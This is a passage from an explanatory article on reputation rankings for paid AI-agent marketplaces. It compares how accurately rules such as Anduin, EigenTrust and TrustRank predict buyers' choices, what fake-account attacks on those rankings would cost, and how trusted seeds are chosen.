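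The other proof covers only the flow rule. The edges leaving the real buyer also form a cut, so no provider can score more than the buyer has spent with its known providers, whatever the attacker pays. This limit has a practical drawback because many providers reach it, and the flow rule produced ties for 78 per cent of buyers.

### The test on 813 buyers

Ramji and colleagues computed ratings from the 90 days ending 21 June 2026, then checked which new provider each buyer paid first in the following 30 days. Of 136,646 buyers, only 3,656 paid anyone again in those 30 days, and 813 of those tried an established provider that was new to them. A buyer had 381 candidates on average, so a random guess would be right about 0.3 per cent of the time.

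The researchers also calculated the minimum an attacker would have to spend to rank its own provider first for all 813 buyers. The table shows the results when edge weights include the payment and a fee of 1.7 cents. The first three rules are simple alternatives to Anduin.

| Rule | Buyer's actual choice ranked first | Cost of first place for all buyers | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
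| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Spending by shared customers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of shared customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Sum | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The paper's headline accuracy for amplified flow, 23.6 per cent, comes from a version that uses the logarithm of the payments. The $8,259 attack cost comes from the version in the table, which is slightly less accurate than counting shared customers. With either version, the difference is about three buyers out of 813. Anduin's advantage is in security, because taking first place from everyone costs 23 times as much, with about the same accuracy. A place in the top 25 costs only 11 times as much, and that may be enough for a fraudster if agents compare several offers.

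Counting the distinct days on which a buyer paid a provider raised the accuracy of amplified flow to 25.5 per cent. An attacker would then have to wait as well as pay, but the researchers left this version out of the cost comparison because they could not put a price on waiting.

Predicting the next purchase tests popularity among similar buyers, not whether the purchase was good. For example, a provider that some software package uses by default would be easy to predict. Some of the purchases may also not be real. The researchers removed payments from an account to itself, but Ling and colleagues found that most x402 payments on Base were between different accounts that showed signs of a common controller.

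The attack costs are also low compared with what some buyers spend. The 813 buyers spent $41,331 together, of which one buyer spent $12,612. Taking first place for that buyer alone costs $291 under amplified flow, so the attack would pay for itself if it diverted 2.3 per cent of a similar amount. Counting shared customers gives far less protection, since the same attack costs $1.86, but even $291 would hardly deter someone targeting a large customer.

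Even these figures may overstate the attacker's loss, because the honest providers it pays deliver something in return. A company that already buys from the same providers as the buyer is in the buyer's neighbourhood through those purchases, and needs only to send some money from the same accounts to a provider it secretly owns.

### If a known provider is dishonest

The proof of the m-dollar limit and the attack costs both assume that the attacker controls none of the buyer's known providers. That is a large assumption, because a payment doesn't show that the buyer was satisfied, and under Anduin's rules a provider that cheats a buyer once becomes one of that buyer's known providers. Just over half of the buyer–provider pairs in the data had only one payment between them, and some of those payments may have been for failed trials.

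Suppose a buyer once paid such a provider $4. The attacker creates 1,000 false customers, each of which sends $4 to that provider and $4 to the attacker's new one. The attacker gets this money back, so the only cost is 2,000 fees, or $34. The new provider scores $4,000 under both the sum rule and the amplified rule, but only $4 under the flow rule, because all flow to it must pass through the buyer's own $4 payment. The flow rule is therefore the only one of the three that limits the damage from a bad anchor, although it ranks least accurately.

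Seeds in a recursive ranking have the same weakness. If A and B share the restart equally in the three-agent network and B switches all its trust to a closed group, the group gets 71 per cent of the total. Kamvar and colleagues warn that no pre-trusted peer should belong to a malicious group, and suggest choosing very few such peers, for example the designers of the network.

A short list is easier to check, but each name on it has more influence. One of TrustRank's 178 seeds could pass at least 0.85/178, or 0.48 per cent, of all trust to a closed group, which equals the combined score of 148,000 average sites. In simulations of fake-account attacks, *Flow-based reputation* (2012) found that having more pre-trusted users made the scores more robust, although the choice of starting trust had little effect overall.

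Keeping the seeds' identities secret may help protect them. In EigenTrust, only the pre-trusted peers themselves need to know their status, and they rarely have the highest scores, so an attacker can't easily tell whom to bribe. But secrecy prevents users from checking whether the choice of seeds was fair. It also doesn't help if an operator replaces a seed's model, so someone has to keep testing the seeds after choosing them.

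### Who chooses the seeds?

Kamvar and colleagues recommend using the first peers to join a network as seeds, since people who helped build it have little reason to destroy it. This is less convincing for a public marketplace, where the earliest arrivals may be speculators. A company that runs its own agents can choose seeds easily, but participants in an open market would have to agree on someone to choose them, and that person could favour friends or sell places on the list.

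Shi and Joo object that hand-made lists don't work well where participants use pseudonyms. Their method, TraceRank, instead uses outside data such as trading records, an owner's standing on social networks, or labels for known organisations. They present this as a way to avoid privileged curators, but somebody still has to decide which data count and by how much. A successful currency trader may also be a poor judge of translation services. They also suggest using ratings from ERC-8004, but this would bring that registry's fake reviews into the part of the calculation meant to keep fakes out.

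Anduin avoids the choice by building the list from each buyer's own payments, and nobody can add to the list without getting the buyer to pay. The quality of the ranking then depends on how well the buyer chose its first few providers, when it knew least about the market.

### Newcomers

An anchored ranking gives an honest newcomer the same score as an isolated fake, because neither has a path from the seeds. In the TrustRank data, 13.2 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links and scored zero. Gyöngyi and colleagues considered this acceptable because such sites would appear low in search results anyway. But a new translation agent has to appear in some user's results before anyone can hire it.

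When peers with a score of zero offer a file, EigenTrust picks one of them as the source 10 per cent of the time. This gives newcomers a chance to be chosen, but they share it with every fake identity. If an attacker registers 99 identities for each honest newcomer, and all of them offer the file, the honest newcomers get 0.1 per cent of the downloads. The rule therefore works only if something else, such as an entry fee, limits the number of identities.

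In AgentValve, a new provider pays a fee that it can't recover and receives the same amount of capacity from one of the system's seeds, called TrustRoots. An agent that pays $10 can accept $10 of business through that seed and then earn more capacity from satisfied clients. An attacker gains nothing by paying $10 for the chance to steal $10. But honest providers also have to pay before they have earned anything, and the system depends on the seeds being honest.

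In Anduin, a new provider has no rating until another customer of one of the buyer's known providers pays it. A new buyer has no known providers, so it gets no ranking. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a curated list of providers, so somebody still has to choose seeds. A buyer's first payment is enough to produce ratings, but those ratings depend entirely on that one purchase.

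### Doing without pre-trusted agents

Cotronei and colleagues try to avoid these problems by deriving the seeds from the trust matrix itself. Their earlier method replaced EigenTrust's hand-picked peers with especially trustworthy agents, selected automatically from the pattern of trust. It failed when malicious agents worked as a group, because they could make one another look trustworthy. The newer method also clusters agents and looks for groups whose members trust one another highly but get little trust from everyone else. In their experiments, it detected as many malicious agents as EigenTrust did and wrongly flagged far fewer honest ones.

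The definition doesn't fit every case. Three honest specialists who often hire one another but have few outside clients would match it, while colluders who also do some real work for outsiders might not.

A procedure that chooses seeds only from the pattern of arrows is still symmetric, so Cheng and Friedman's theorem applies to it, and an attacker that copies the entire network also gets copies of its seeds. Clustering may well catch ordinary colluders, who don't copy the entire network, but it can't replace information from outside the graph.

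Nasrulin and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is general. They conjecture that a reputation system can have at most two of three properties: it resists false identities, it needs no trusted party, and it can assess any kind of work. A trusted authority can verify identities and judge any work, but everyone has to trust it. Cryptographic proofs need no authority, but they work better for tasks such as storing a file than for tasks such as translating one. Ratings by other participants can cover any work without an authority, but false identities can distort them.

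This is a conjecture, and a similar claim has already needed revision. Seuken and Parkes argued that reputation systems with three particular features can't prevent certain highly profitable attacks that use false identities. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues proved that that claim doesn't hold under a more rigorous definition of what the attacker gains. Designers may therefore be able to limit the profit from false identities even where they can't eliminate it, as MeritRank is designed to do.

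### One ranking or many

EigenTrust and TrustRank use the same seeds for everyone, so all their users see the same ranking, while Anduin and personalised PageRank produce one for each user. Two seeds can put different agents first, as in the three-agent network, without either order being wrong. But when rankings differ between users, C can't truthfully advertise itself as the top-ranked agent, and an auditor checking the platform for favouritism would have to examine every user's ranking.

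Personal rankings also help when users disagree for good reasons. Prost cites a study of the review site Epinions in which a significant fraction of members were controversial, trusted by some and distrusted by others. One public score would hide that disagreement. The study describes the choice between public and personal scores as a balance between the tyranny of the majority and echo chambers. An agent that sees only what similar buyers have bought may never find a better provider that those buyers haven't used.

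Kamvar and colleagues suggest mixing the two:

personal score = d × public score + (1 − d) × own experience

where d is between 0 and 1. A client that has had bad service from a widely respected translator can then avoid it, even if the translator treats everyone else well. The public part still covers agents the client has never met, and an auditor can check that part once for all users.
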